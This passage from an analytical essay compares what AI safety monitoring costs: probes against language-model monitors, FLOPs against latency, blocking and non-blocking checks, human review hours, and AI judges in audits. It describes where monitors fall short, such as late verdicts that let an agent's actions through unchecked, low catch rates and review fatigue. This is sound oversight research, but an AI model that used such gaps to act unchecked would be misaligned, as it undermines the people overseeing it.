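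A business that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text, so it would be in the second position. The model's provider is in the first, though it still has to copy the activations out of the software that runs the model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured an added delay of at most 0.067% from this copying. In *Undercurrent* (2026), eight small probes took 2.7% of the time per token on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

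Retraining part of the protected model as a detector is a middle option between a probe and a separate model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the final layer, and the resulting detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. By the 2N rule, a classifier of that size adds 25% to the protected model's computation, while running one extra layer of an 80-layer model adds a little over 1%. Their linear probes performed as well as a classifier 2% of the model's size. Replacing that classifier with a probe therefore saves computation equal to about 2% of the protected model's, even though the probe needs thousands of times less computation than the classifier.

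### McKenzie and colleagues: a saving of a million times

The best-known figure for probes is probably the "six orders-of-magnitude" saving in computation that McKenzie and colleagues report. Their probes pick out high-stakes interactions for a closer look. These are interactions where the text suggests that significant harm could follow, such as requests for medical advice, though the user and the model may both be behaving well.

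The researchers trained the probes on about 8,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote in several languages and tones, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on about 6,500 samples from six other datasets, including medical records and chatbot conversations. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and people checked some of the labels. For comparison, the researchers prompted six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to do the same task, and fine-tuned four of the smaller ones for it.

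McKenzie and colleagues chose an attention probe, which computes two scores for every token, one for how high the stakes look and one for how much weight the token deserves. It reached a mean AUC of 0.916, comparable to models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best monitor, the prompted 70B model, scored 0.929 in one part of the paper and 0.970 in another, so it is unclear how far behind the probe was. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best monitor caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

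The probe mistakenly rated a question about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Extra training on as few as 32 examples from the test settings improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70B model.

The paper estimates that the attention probe uses 16,384 FLOPs per token. The table compares this with four of the monitors, using the paper's formulas but omitting the part of attention that grows with sequence length.

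| Monitor | FLOPs per token | Multiple of the probe's cost | Share of the protected model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 16,384 | 1 | 0.00001% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 billion | 122,000 | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 977,000 | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.6 billion | 3.3 million | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 8.5 million | 100% |

The million-fold reduction in FLOPs is relative to a prompted 8B monitor. That monitor is a fair baseline for average accuracy, where it and the probe are close, but it caught more cases than the probe at a 1% false alarm rate. The probe's FLOP count also appears to be half what it should be. The probe computes two scores per token, each requiring 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 32,768 FLOPs. The formula that Guan and colleagues give for the same design agrees with this total. Using the corrected count,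 the reduction would be about half a million-fold.

The operator's overall saving is much smaller. The protected model needs 140 billion FLOPs per token and the 8B monitor adds 16 billion, so replacing the monitor with the probe cuts the total from 156 billion to 140 billion, or by about 10%. An operator who had to run the 70B model only to get activations for the probe would instead use nearly nine times as much computation as the 8B monitor needs. McKenzie and colleagues state that they assume the activations require no extra computation, and that they leave out the computation used to train the probes and the other monitors.

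### Where the parameter count misleads

For mixture-of-experts models, N must be the number of active parameters. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which generated the conversations in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion at a time. A 4B monitor that reads everything this model processes therefore has an overhead of about 100%. Counting all 26 billion parameters would give 15%. All 26 billion still have to fit in memory, which the FLOP count doesn't show.

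**Low-precision arithmetic.** Operators often store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 to make it run faster. The H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic is twice its 16-bit rate, so a monitor can become up to twice as fast with no change in its FLOPs. If the 8-bit numbers are integers, the multiplications aren't floating-point operations, and a strict FLOP count would omit most of the computation. Comparisons should still count these operations and state the precision.

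Companies often keep their models' parameter counts secret. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues say that one of Anthropic's classifiers is about a third of the size of another, so a reader can tell that it needs about a third of the computation per token. To estimate the overhead, the reader would also need to know the size of the monitor relative to the model it protects. Without that ratio, an outsider has to trust the company's figure.

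**Monitors that reason.** *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* estimates that a chain of thought multiplies the tokens a monitor writes by 10 to 100. If the 4B monitor in the earlier example writes 1,000 tokens instead of 10, its overhead rises from 6.9% to 10.6%. The increase is modest because the monitor still reads more than it writes. Averaging five such answers raises the overhead to about 26%.

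Cost estimates sometimes leave this reasoning out. Kramár and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitors working alongside a probe, and did not count Pro's reasoning tokens, though Pro often wrote many more than the minimum of 128. Flash still performed better at every level of cost, so counting those tokens would only have strengthened the result. The extra computation does not always improve detection. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, reasoning before the verdict raised Gemma-3-12B's AUC from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.970 to 0.928.

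### What FLOPs compare well and what they miss

FLOPs work best for comparing similar monitors, such as two language models that read the same transcripts and write verdicts of similar length. The count doesn't depend on server load or software efficiency. Readers can also recompute it from a few published numbers, which makes mistakes like the two in the probe calculations easy to find.

FLOP comparisons between very different kinds of work are less reliable. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, the monitor re-reads the conversation in a separate pass, but a version built into the agent's own pass would need only the probe's final calculation. For Qwen3-8B and a 3,000-token conversation, the 2N rule gives 48 trillion FLOPs for the separate pass, against about 8,000 for the final calculation. The FLOP counts differ by a factor of about six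 billion, but the measured times differ by only about four orders of magnitude. FLOPs also don't reflect how much faster a model reads than it writes.

The formula also covers only the marginal cost of running a monitor, not the cost of building one, which can be high for reasons other than arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on texts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. They attribute the increase to the software repeatedly moving activations on and off the chips, which didn't have enough memory to hold them.

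## Time: delay, throughput and why they depart from the FLOP count

Two jobs with the same number of FLOPs can take very different amounts of time on the same chip. Time can also be measured in several ways. Latency is the delay between a request and its result. Throughput is the amount of work a machine finishes per unit of time. Accelerator-seconds are the number of chips a job occupies multiplied by how long it occupies them. An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, usually a GPU, so most papers write GPU-seconds.

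*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a machine that processes a batch of 100 items in one second. Its throughput is 100 items per second, but its latency is one second, because no result arrives sooner. If the machine is a single GPU, each item takes 0.01 GPU-seconds. Spreading the batch over eight GPUs might cut the wait to 0.2 seconds, but the job would then take 1.6 GPU-seconds instead of one, making it more expensive even though users get their results sooner.

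### Reading, writing and batching

A model reads a whole prompt in one forward pass but needs another pass for each token it writes, since each token depends on the ones before it. By the 2N rule, reading and writing take the same number of FLOPs per token. But the chip also has to fetch the model's weights from memory in every pass.

For an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights on an H100, the ideal times are as follows. They leave out attention.

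| | Reading 1,000 tokens | Writing 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 16 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Forward passes | 1 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic at peak rate | 16 ms | 16 ms |
| Fetching the weights | 4.8 ms | 4,800 ms |
| Ideal time (the longer of the two) | 16 ms | 4,800 ms |

Writing a token takes about 295 times as long as reading one, though both use the same number of FLOPs. This is because arithmetic limits the speed of reading, while memory limits the speed of writing. So a monitor that reads a long transcript and returns one score can be quick, but one that writes a page of reasoning before scoring will be slow even if the transcript is short.

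Operators recover much of the lost time by batching, or processing several requests at once. If 24 users are waiting for answers, the chip can fetch the weights once and use them to write the next token of all 24 answers. In the ideal case, each user still waits 4.8 seconds for 1,000 tokens, but each answer takes 0.2 GPU-seconds. The gain could continue up to about 295 requests, when the arithmetic would take as long as the fetching. Real services stop gaining earlier because the chip also has to fetch each request's own KV cache.

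### TOPLOC: checking an answer by re-reading it

A model can process existing text faster than it can generate new text, which makes one kind of verification fast. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) is designed for customers who can't tell which model a provider ran. Once every 32 tokens during generation, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A checker with a copy of the same model then feeds it the prompt and the finished answer together. Since the whole text already exists, the model can recompute the activations in one pass, and the checker compares them with the fingerprints.

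The two sets of activations never match exactly, because the reading pass does its arithmetic in a different order and rounds differently. The method therefore allows small differences, and it uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. In Ong and colleagues' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms.

The abstract says only that the check is "significantly faster" than the original run. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a reasoning model whose training relied on answers from untrusted computers, gives the figure of "up to 100×" faster for TOPLOC. That figure is plausible for a single answer, where the ideal ratio above is 295. But a busy provider generates many answers at once, and the checker has to read all of them. If the provider works in batches of 24, the ideal saving in GPU-seconds is only about 12-fold. Long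 answers increase the saving again, because the caches slow down generation.

The checker does about as much arithmetic as the provider did, so checking every answer has an overhead of about 100% in FLOPs. *INTELLECT-2* reduces this by checking a random sample. The provider doesn't know which answers will be checked and loses its reward if it fails a check, so it has a reason to be honest on all of them. Checking one answer in ten would reduce the overhead to about 10% in FLOPs and 1% or less in GPU-seconds.

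### One comparison in several units

*The Agent Knew* is unusually useful here because it measures the same two monitors in FLOPs, tokens, seconds and GPU-seconds. Both are meant to detect when an agent is about to take an unauthorized action. One is a linear probe on the agent's activations. The other is a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, that reads the agent's history and written reasoning, then reasons before it answers. Just before the action, the language model is only slightly more accurate than the probe.

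The paper tests them on four agents. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss are mixture-of-experts models, and Muse and Qwen3.8 are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. This table gives the monitor's FLOPs for its best case, in which it caches whatever it has already read.

| Agent | Active parameters | Readout, FLOPs | Agent's turn, FLOPs | Monitor, FLOPs | Monitor ÷ agent, FLOPs | Monitor ÷ agent, seconds |
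|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 3.6 billion | 58,000 | 1.7 trillion | 110 trillion | 64 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-4 | 3.8 billion | 56,000 | 2.8 trillion | 110 trillion | 41 | 3.8 |
| Muse | 26.5 billion | 133,000 | 14 trillion | 110 trillion | 7.7 | not given |
| Qwen3.8 | 25.6 billion | 102,000 | 32 trillion | 130 trillion | 4.0 | 1.1 |

**Dense and mixture-of-experts agents.** The monitor uses 4 to 8 times as much compute as a dense agent's turn and 41 to 64 times as much as a mixture-of-experts agent's turn. The monitor's compute hardly changes from row to row, so nearly all of the difference comes from the agent's turn. Qwen3.8 uses about 7 times as many parameters per token as gpt-oss, and its turns are 2.7 times as long (roughly 600 tokens against 220). Together these account for the 16-fold difference between the two ratios, after a small correction for the monitor's slightly longer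 work on Qwen3.8. If an operator switches from a dense agent to a mixture-of-experts one, the relative overhead of monitoring rises steeply, though the monitor's compute may stay the same. The obvious response is to use a mixture-of-experts model as the monitor too.

Caching matters less than it might seem because the monitor still has to write its reasoning, which averages 1,823 tokens per call and makes up about 85% of what remains after caching. Without caching, the ratios run from 7 to 108.

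A monitor call running alone on an H100 takes 33 seconds. The arithmetic would take less than a quarter of a second at the chip's peak rate. If the weights are 16-bit numbers, fetching them from memory takes at least 15 milliseconds per token, or 28 seconds for 1,823 tokens, which accounts for most of the call's time.

The agents also write slowly, which is why the ratios in seconds are so much lower than the ratios in FLOPs. A turn takes 5.8 seconds for gpt-oss, 8.8 for Gemma-4 and 30 for Qwen3.8. The ratios in seconds are less reliable than the FLOP ratios. Going by average turn lengths, the same model, Qwen3.8, needs about 50 milliseconds per token as an agent and only 18 as the monitor. The agents may have run on slower software, or the 24 turns in the timing sample may have been longer than average. By the same estimate, gpt-oss needs about 26 milliseconds per token with a seventh of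 Qwen3.8's active parameters, far more than its memory traffic would require. *The Framework Tax* (2023), which studies this kind of mismatch, reports that FLOP counts often fail to predict real speed.

When the researchers ran 24 monitor calls together, each used an average of 3.2 GPU-seconds, about a tenth of what a call uses on its own. But the whole batch took about 76 GPU-seconds, so on a single GPU the last verdict would arrive more than a minute after the start. Perfect batching would have cut GPU time per call by a factor of 24. Part of the shortfall comes from the longest calls, which may use up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning and keep the GPU busy after most of the others have finished.

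The monitor's 3.2 GPU-seconds and the 5.8 seconds of a gpt-oss turn don't show that monitoring takes about half as much GPU time as the agent, because the monitor's figure is for batched calls and the agent's is for a turn that runs alone. An operator would batch the agents as well, so the comparison should use batched figures for both.

Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model less than a dense one, because different requests often need different experts, which are separate blocks of parameters. Gemma-4 picks 8 of its 128 experts for each token. If 24 requests picked experts at random, they would together need about 101, so the chip would have to fetch most of the model. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs larger batches before its saving in FLOPs turns into a similar saving in time.

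The monitor uses about a billion times as many FLOPs as the readout, but the gap in time is smaller. The readout itself takes 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor, and the monitor takes 1.7 to 3.7 million times as long. But the tested system ran an extra forward pass to collect the activations. With that pass included, scoring an action with the readout takes 32 to 97 milliseconds, and the monitor takes about 340 to 1,000 times as long. All three comparisons are correct, and the last comes closest to the delay a user of the tested system would notice. An operator who built the readout into the agent's own forward pass could get much closer to the millionfold gap.

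### Rankings that change with the unit

So far the monitor has always used more resources than the agent, and only the size of the gap has changed. The ranking of the agents by this gap can also change. Without caching, the monitor processes 16.4 times as many tokens per turn as Muse, the highest ratio of the four agents. In FLOPs, however, the ratio is 16 for Muse and 108 for gpt-oss.

Dehghani and colleagues made the general case in 2021 that cost measures can disagree. They compared three language model designs by parameter count, FLOPs and throughput, and the ranking by parameters was the reverse of the ranking by the other two measures. The Universal Transformer looks efficient by parameter count because it reuses the same parameters in every layer, but it does as much arithmetic as a model with separate layers. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, performs well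 for its FLOPs and speed even though its huge number of parameters makes it look wasteful.

They found something similar with image models, where the better choice between adding layers and widening the existing ones depended on the measure. A chip can work on all parts of a wide layer at once, but it has to finish one layer before it starts the next.

"The Efficiency Misnomer" uses its title for any claim of efficiency that relies on one favourable measure, which researchers may choose without meaning to mislead. It doesn't recommend speed as the single right measure either. Speed depends on the chip, the software and the programmer's skill, so two laboratories can get different speeds for the same monitor, although its FLOP count is the same in both. Anyone measuring the cost of oversight therefore has good reason to publish both figures, along with the hardware and the batch size.

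### Checks that block and checks that don't

How much a monitor's latency matters depends on what has to wait for it. A blocking check holds something back until the verdict arrives. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks each request before the company's agent sees it and each response before the customer sees it. Both checks have to block, so the customer waits for both. The paper gives the delay from a medium-sized or large reasoning model as a reason not to use such a model for every request.

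Some checks can run alongside the work instead. In the invented chatbot service from the first section, the monitor takes 0.3 seconds, which delays the first word from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. If the monitor and the protected model started together and the service held back the first word until the monitor finished, the word would appear after 0.3 seconds. The monitor would add no delay but would use the same amount of computation. The service would waste a little work on requests it refuses. Running the two together is safe for a chatbot that only produces text. An agent can do harm before it shows the user anything, so its actions would also have to wait for the monitor.

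A check can also run after an action, when its verdict comes too late to prevent that action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) builds its design for monitoring agents around this distinction. Software that holds an operation back can still block it, while software that only observes can call in a person, stop later steps or try to repair the damage. The system can guarantee prevention only if it holds every harmful operation and a failed or missing verdict blocks it.

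Ferrando's example is an agent that handles computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies a fix and sends a report outside the company. If an alarm comes a minute late, the operators can probably undo the fix by restoring the checkpoint, but the recipient already has the report, and the operators can only prevent the next one. So a late check may be good enough for reversible actions and nearly useless for irreversible ones.

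As a blocking check, the 33-second monitor in *The Agent Knew* would stretch an average gpt-oss turn from 5.8 seconds to about 39. If it ran alongside the agent, the agent would keep its speed but finish about five more turns before the monitor finished checking the first. The readout is practical as a blocking check because it would delay each action by less than a tenth of a second. An operator could also combine the two, so that only the actions the readout flags wait for the slower monitor.

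### Averages and slow tails

A blocking check that is usually quick can still be slow often enough to annoy people. Engineers describe this with percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the median time, and 99% finish within the 99th-percentile time.

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. A small language model with 33 million parameters turns the prompt into a list of 384 numbers, which takes about 35 milliseconds, and a simple classifier then scores the list. They timed seven classifiers on 100 requests each, after ten uncounted warm-up runs. These are the times for three of them, in milliseconds.

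| | Logistic regression | LightGBM | HistGradientBoosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the components | 38.0 | 37.6 | 44.7 |
| End to end, median | 40.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 |
| End to end, mean | 53.2 | 54.9 | 69.8 |
| End to end, 99th percentile | 325.8 | 284.7 | 463.5 |

The first row is the combined time of the language model and the classifier. The end-to-end rows also include converting data, waiting for the GPU and the software's occasional pauses to free memory. These add only a few milliseconds to logistic regression's time for a typical request, but nearly 300 for the slowest. A few very slow requests pull the mean well above the median.

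Ahmed and colleagues aimed to keep latency under 100 milliseconds. All three classifiers meet that target on average, but none meets it at the 99th percentile. The 99th percentile figure is itself unreliable because, with only 100 requests, it depends on the slowest one or two.

The abstract gives a catch rate of 95.9% at "37.6 ms end-to-end latency", but the catch rate is HistGradientBoosting's and the 37.6 milliseconds is LightGBM's component time. The mix-up matters little for the catch rate, which is almost the same for both, but a LightGBM user would wait 55 milliseconds on average. The paper's comparison with other systems uses different means, 65 milliseconds for LightGBM and 53 for HistGradientBoosting, which reverses their order. Slow requests could easily cause such a change, because a single one-second delay among 100 requests raises the mean by 10 milliseconds.

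That comparison also puts Llama Guard 2, a much larger safety classifier, at 255 milliseconds. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they took this number from earlier work and didn't run the classifier on their own hardware. Reflex-Guard is probably faster because it is much smaller, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

Rare slow checks matter more for agents, which may go through many checks in one task. If 1% of checks are slow, a task with 20 checks has an 18% chance of hitting at least one. Ferrando's design gives each monitor a deadline, and the operator decides whether the system lets an action through unchecked or blocks it when the verdict is late. Besides adding delay, slow checks therefore lower the catch rate if the system lets these actions through, or raise the false-alarm rate if it blocks them.

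### Delay as a share of the task

The same delay can look large or small depending on the time it is divided by. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor to check each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. A check takes 600 milliseconds on average, during which the monitor writes about 196 tokens, including a short rationale. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the monitor runs an average of 4.22 checks per task, which take 2.53 seconds in total, or 7.24% of the task time.

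The total must therefore be about 35 seconds, including the monitor's own time. Overhead is usually stated relative to the time without the monitor, which is 32 seconds here, and that gives 7.8%. If the tool call takes a tenth of a second, the same 600-millisecond check makes that step seven times as long.

The monitor's share of total task time is a reasonable measure for someone who hands a task to an agent and comes back later. But it also depends on the agent's speed. If the agent worked twice as fast, the monitor's share would rise from 7% to almost 14% with no change in the monitor. A developer can therefore get a low percentage by testing with a slow agent.

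The number of checks per task also depends on the monitor. ShieldAgent-THU, one of the monitors that Zheng and colleagues compare with their own StepGuard, takes 896 milliseconds per check, about one and a half times as long as StepGuard. Over a whole task it takes 5.25 seconds, more than twice as long, because it also runs more checks (5.86, against 4.22 for StepGuard). Zheng and colleagues instruct the agent to reconsider whenever a monitor blocks a call, so extra blocks may well lead to extra attempts, each of which needs a check.

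## Human hours: reviewing, testing and proving

When a monitor flags a case, a person often has to decide what to do. That takes minutes, while the monitor may have taken only a second. Many AI systems depend on people in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### The arithmetic of rare events

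Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on each of these 1,090 flags need about 182 hours, or an eight-hour day for 23 people.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms, because the service has 9,999 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. Review hours depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

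| | As described | Half the false-alarm rate | Perfect catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total flags | 1,090 | 590 | 1,100 |
| Review hours per day | 182 | 98 | 183 |

Halving the false-alarm rate saves about 83 hours a day, while catching every harmful exchange would add less than two.

The monitor's computation takes much less time than the review. If the monitor resembles the 4B one in the FLOP example, which processes 1,800 tokens per exchange, it needs 14.4 trillion FLOPs for each one. A million exchanges would then take one H100 about 4 hours at its peak rate, or 16 hours at a quarter of that rate. So reviewers work more than ten hours for every hour the chip runs. A monitor twice as large would double the overhead in FLOPs, adding 4 to 16 GPU-hours, but if it also halved the false-alarm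 rate, it would save 83 hours of review.

The time per flag matters as much as the number of flags. If reviewers could dismiss each one in ten seconds, the whole queue would take three hours. Reviewers might also miss some of the harmful exchanges they see. If they recognize only 80% of them, the service catches 72 a day instead of 90.

None of this work uncovers the ten harmful exchanges that the monitor missed, which are among the 999,000 it did not flag. A reviewer who picked unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 100,000 to find one, which would take nearly 17,000 hours at ten minutes each. Estimating the catch rate on a test set of known harmful cases takes far less time, but someone has to write and label the cases, and they may not resemble the real ones.

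### How to count the hours

Ten minutes per flag is an assumption, and the real figure is harder to measure than it seems. Some of the better evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which timed 36 people as they oversaw an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect that the checks didn't detect in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

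In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Minutes per defect fixed, about 20 by these averages, is a better measure than minutes per task, which favors the failed reviews because they took 46% less time. Both measures include time spent instructing the agent and repairing the code, and repairs probably account for some of the five-minute difference between caught and missed defects.

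Self-reports would have been a poor substitute for timing the reviews. After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks, so a survey of this kind can't reliably show which of two reviewers is more careful.

Activity logs can miss real work. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they caught a defect, and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, which software that counts only keystrokes would leave out.

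How much oversight an hour provides also depends on who does the work. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If beginners' misses were independent of each other, it would take about five beginners to match one advanced programmer. It could take more in practice, because some defects were hard for nearly everyone (success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks). The percentages are rough, since there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

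More checking of the same sort might not have helped much. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks and recognized it in 30. In the second half of the session, after seeing their earlier results, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Practice or easier tasks may explain part of this improvement. If feedback caused the rest, the human hours should include time spent training reviewers, because training changes how much they achieve in each later hour.

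Attention may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for reviewers in the invented service, who see long runs of false alarms.

Timesheets don't record reviewers' fatigue. *When Help Hurts*, a paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues on AI coding assistants, measures a hidden burden of verification and connects it to stress and fatigue, according to the CHI 2026 map's review. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a commentary on a Harvard Business Review study, describes a higher risk of burnout where AI use requires more oversight, and more errors among employees under mental strain. When tired reviewers make more mistakes, the catch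 rate falls, even if they spend the same time on each case.

Oversight also takes time before and between reviews. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers begin overseeing agents while they configure them and plan the work, so timing only the final review underestimates the hours spent. Waiting is harder to classify. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked. That time counts as oversight if the person has to stay available, but not if they can do something else.

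Suppose the invented service's reviewers spend three quarters of their paid time on flags and the rest on training, breaks and waiting. The 182 hours of review then become about 242 paid hours. Either figure is fine to publish if it comes with a description of who the reviewers were, how their time was measured and what share of the problems they caught.

### READY: sending people the doubtful cases

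An operator can reduce review by sending people only the cases the AI is likely to have got wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical case, the system must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, then gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the case goes to a human reviewer.

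The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. To qualify, a system had to reach the target of 76% reliability even at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. These are the results for five of the systems. The first column comes from the half used to choose thresholds, and the others come from the test half.

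| System | Accuracy alone | Cases reviewed | Reliability with review | Lowest reviewer success rate that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | none |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 differ in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they work alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more reviews. Sonnet's stated confidence better predicts whether it is right, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.60 for GPT-5.4. When the operator accepts only the more confident verdicts, about 84% of Sonnet's are correct, against 78% of GPT-5.4's.

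The paper describes this as more human work "for the same reliability", but the two systems shared only a target, which both overshot. Sonnet reached the higher reliability with fewer reviews, so the comparison understates its advantage. In other pairs, overshooting makes the comparison misleading. Qwen's confidence is a better guide than MiniMax's, yet Qwen needs nearly twice as many reviews because the nearest threshold it can use raises its reliability to 87.4%. A system that states only a few confidence values gives the operator few thresholds to choose from. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. They also picked the GPT-5.4 and Sonnet pair in advance to illustrate their point, so the gap between those two isn't typical of systems with equal accuracy.

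The study counts the cases people would review but not the hours they would spend. Of the 375 test cases, GPT-5.4 would send 147 to reviewers and Sonnet would send 111. If Sonnet's cases took a third longer to review on average, perhaps because they were harder, the total hours would be about equal.

No clinician reviewed these cases for the study either. Chatrath and colleagues assume that reviewers get 90% of them right, and they report how far that rate could fall before each system stopped qualifying. At 75%, Sonnet would still qualify but GPT-5.4 wouldn't. The 39% success rate in the coding experiment is a good reason to measure reviewers' success instead of assuming it, although the figure itself doesn't carry over to clinicians, who would have different skills and would know that a case was doubtful.

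The saving also shrinks quickly as the target rises. A target of 76% is only a few points above what these two systems achieve alone. At a target of 85%, every system would have to send more than 90% of cases to a person, so a hospital would save hardly any reviews. No policy in the study can exceed 90% reliability, because that is the assumed success rate of the reviewers.

### Testing: when an AI judge can save human labels

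In an audit, testers estimate how often a model fails by having people label a sample of its answers as acceptable or not. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are acceptable. Estimating that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,825 labels. At ten minutes per label, that is about 304 hours of work. Some audits also pay people to attack the system, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

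Having a language model judge the answers can save human time. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge agreeing with people on 90% of answers can still put a model's score as much as 10 points too high or too low. These errors can differ between models, so they can also put the models in the wrong order.

Testers can correct for this with a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a very large set of answers, people label a small random sample, and the testers use the sample to estimate the judge's average error:

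estimate = judge's average score on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small set

The corrected estimate is right on average, even if the judge is biased. How much human work it saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With unlimited labels from the judge, testers need 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as they would without a judge.

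Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can save more, provided that every label is a simple yes or no and the method doesn't model how the labels depend on the particular prompt. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges succeeds. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. The testers in the example would still need at least 913 labels and 152 hours, even if the judge scored a billion answers.

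A calculation shows why the limit is plausible. The model in the example fails on 5% of prompts. Suppose the judge is also wrong on 5% of them. At best, the judge would catch every failure and all its errors would be false alarms, which would make up half of its alarms. People would still have to find out how many alarms were false. In this best case, ρ² is 0.47, so the judge saves 47% of the labels.

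The experiments in the paper mostly show smaller savings. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the judges saved fewer than half the labels in every case except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Those judges are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models people use, so a newer judge faces the same limit when it evaluates a model that is newer still.

For rare harms, the limit applies even to judges that seem excellent. The monitor in the invented service is wrong about 1,010 exchanges in a million, so it agrees with the truth 99.9% of the time. But only 100 of those million exchanges are harmful, so the monitor makes about ten times as many errors as there are harmful exchanges. As a result, ρ² is only about 0.07, and the monitor would save testers about 7% of the labels they need to estimate the rate of harm from a uniform random sample.

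Several situations fall outside the theorem:

- **The judge is better than the model.** For prediction-powered inference, if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. This can happen when a strong model judges a weak one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with factoring.
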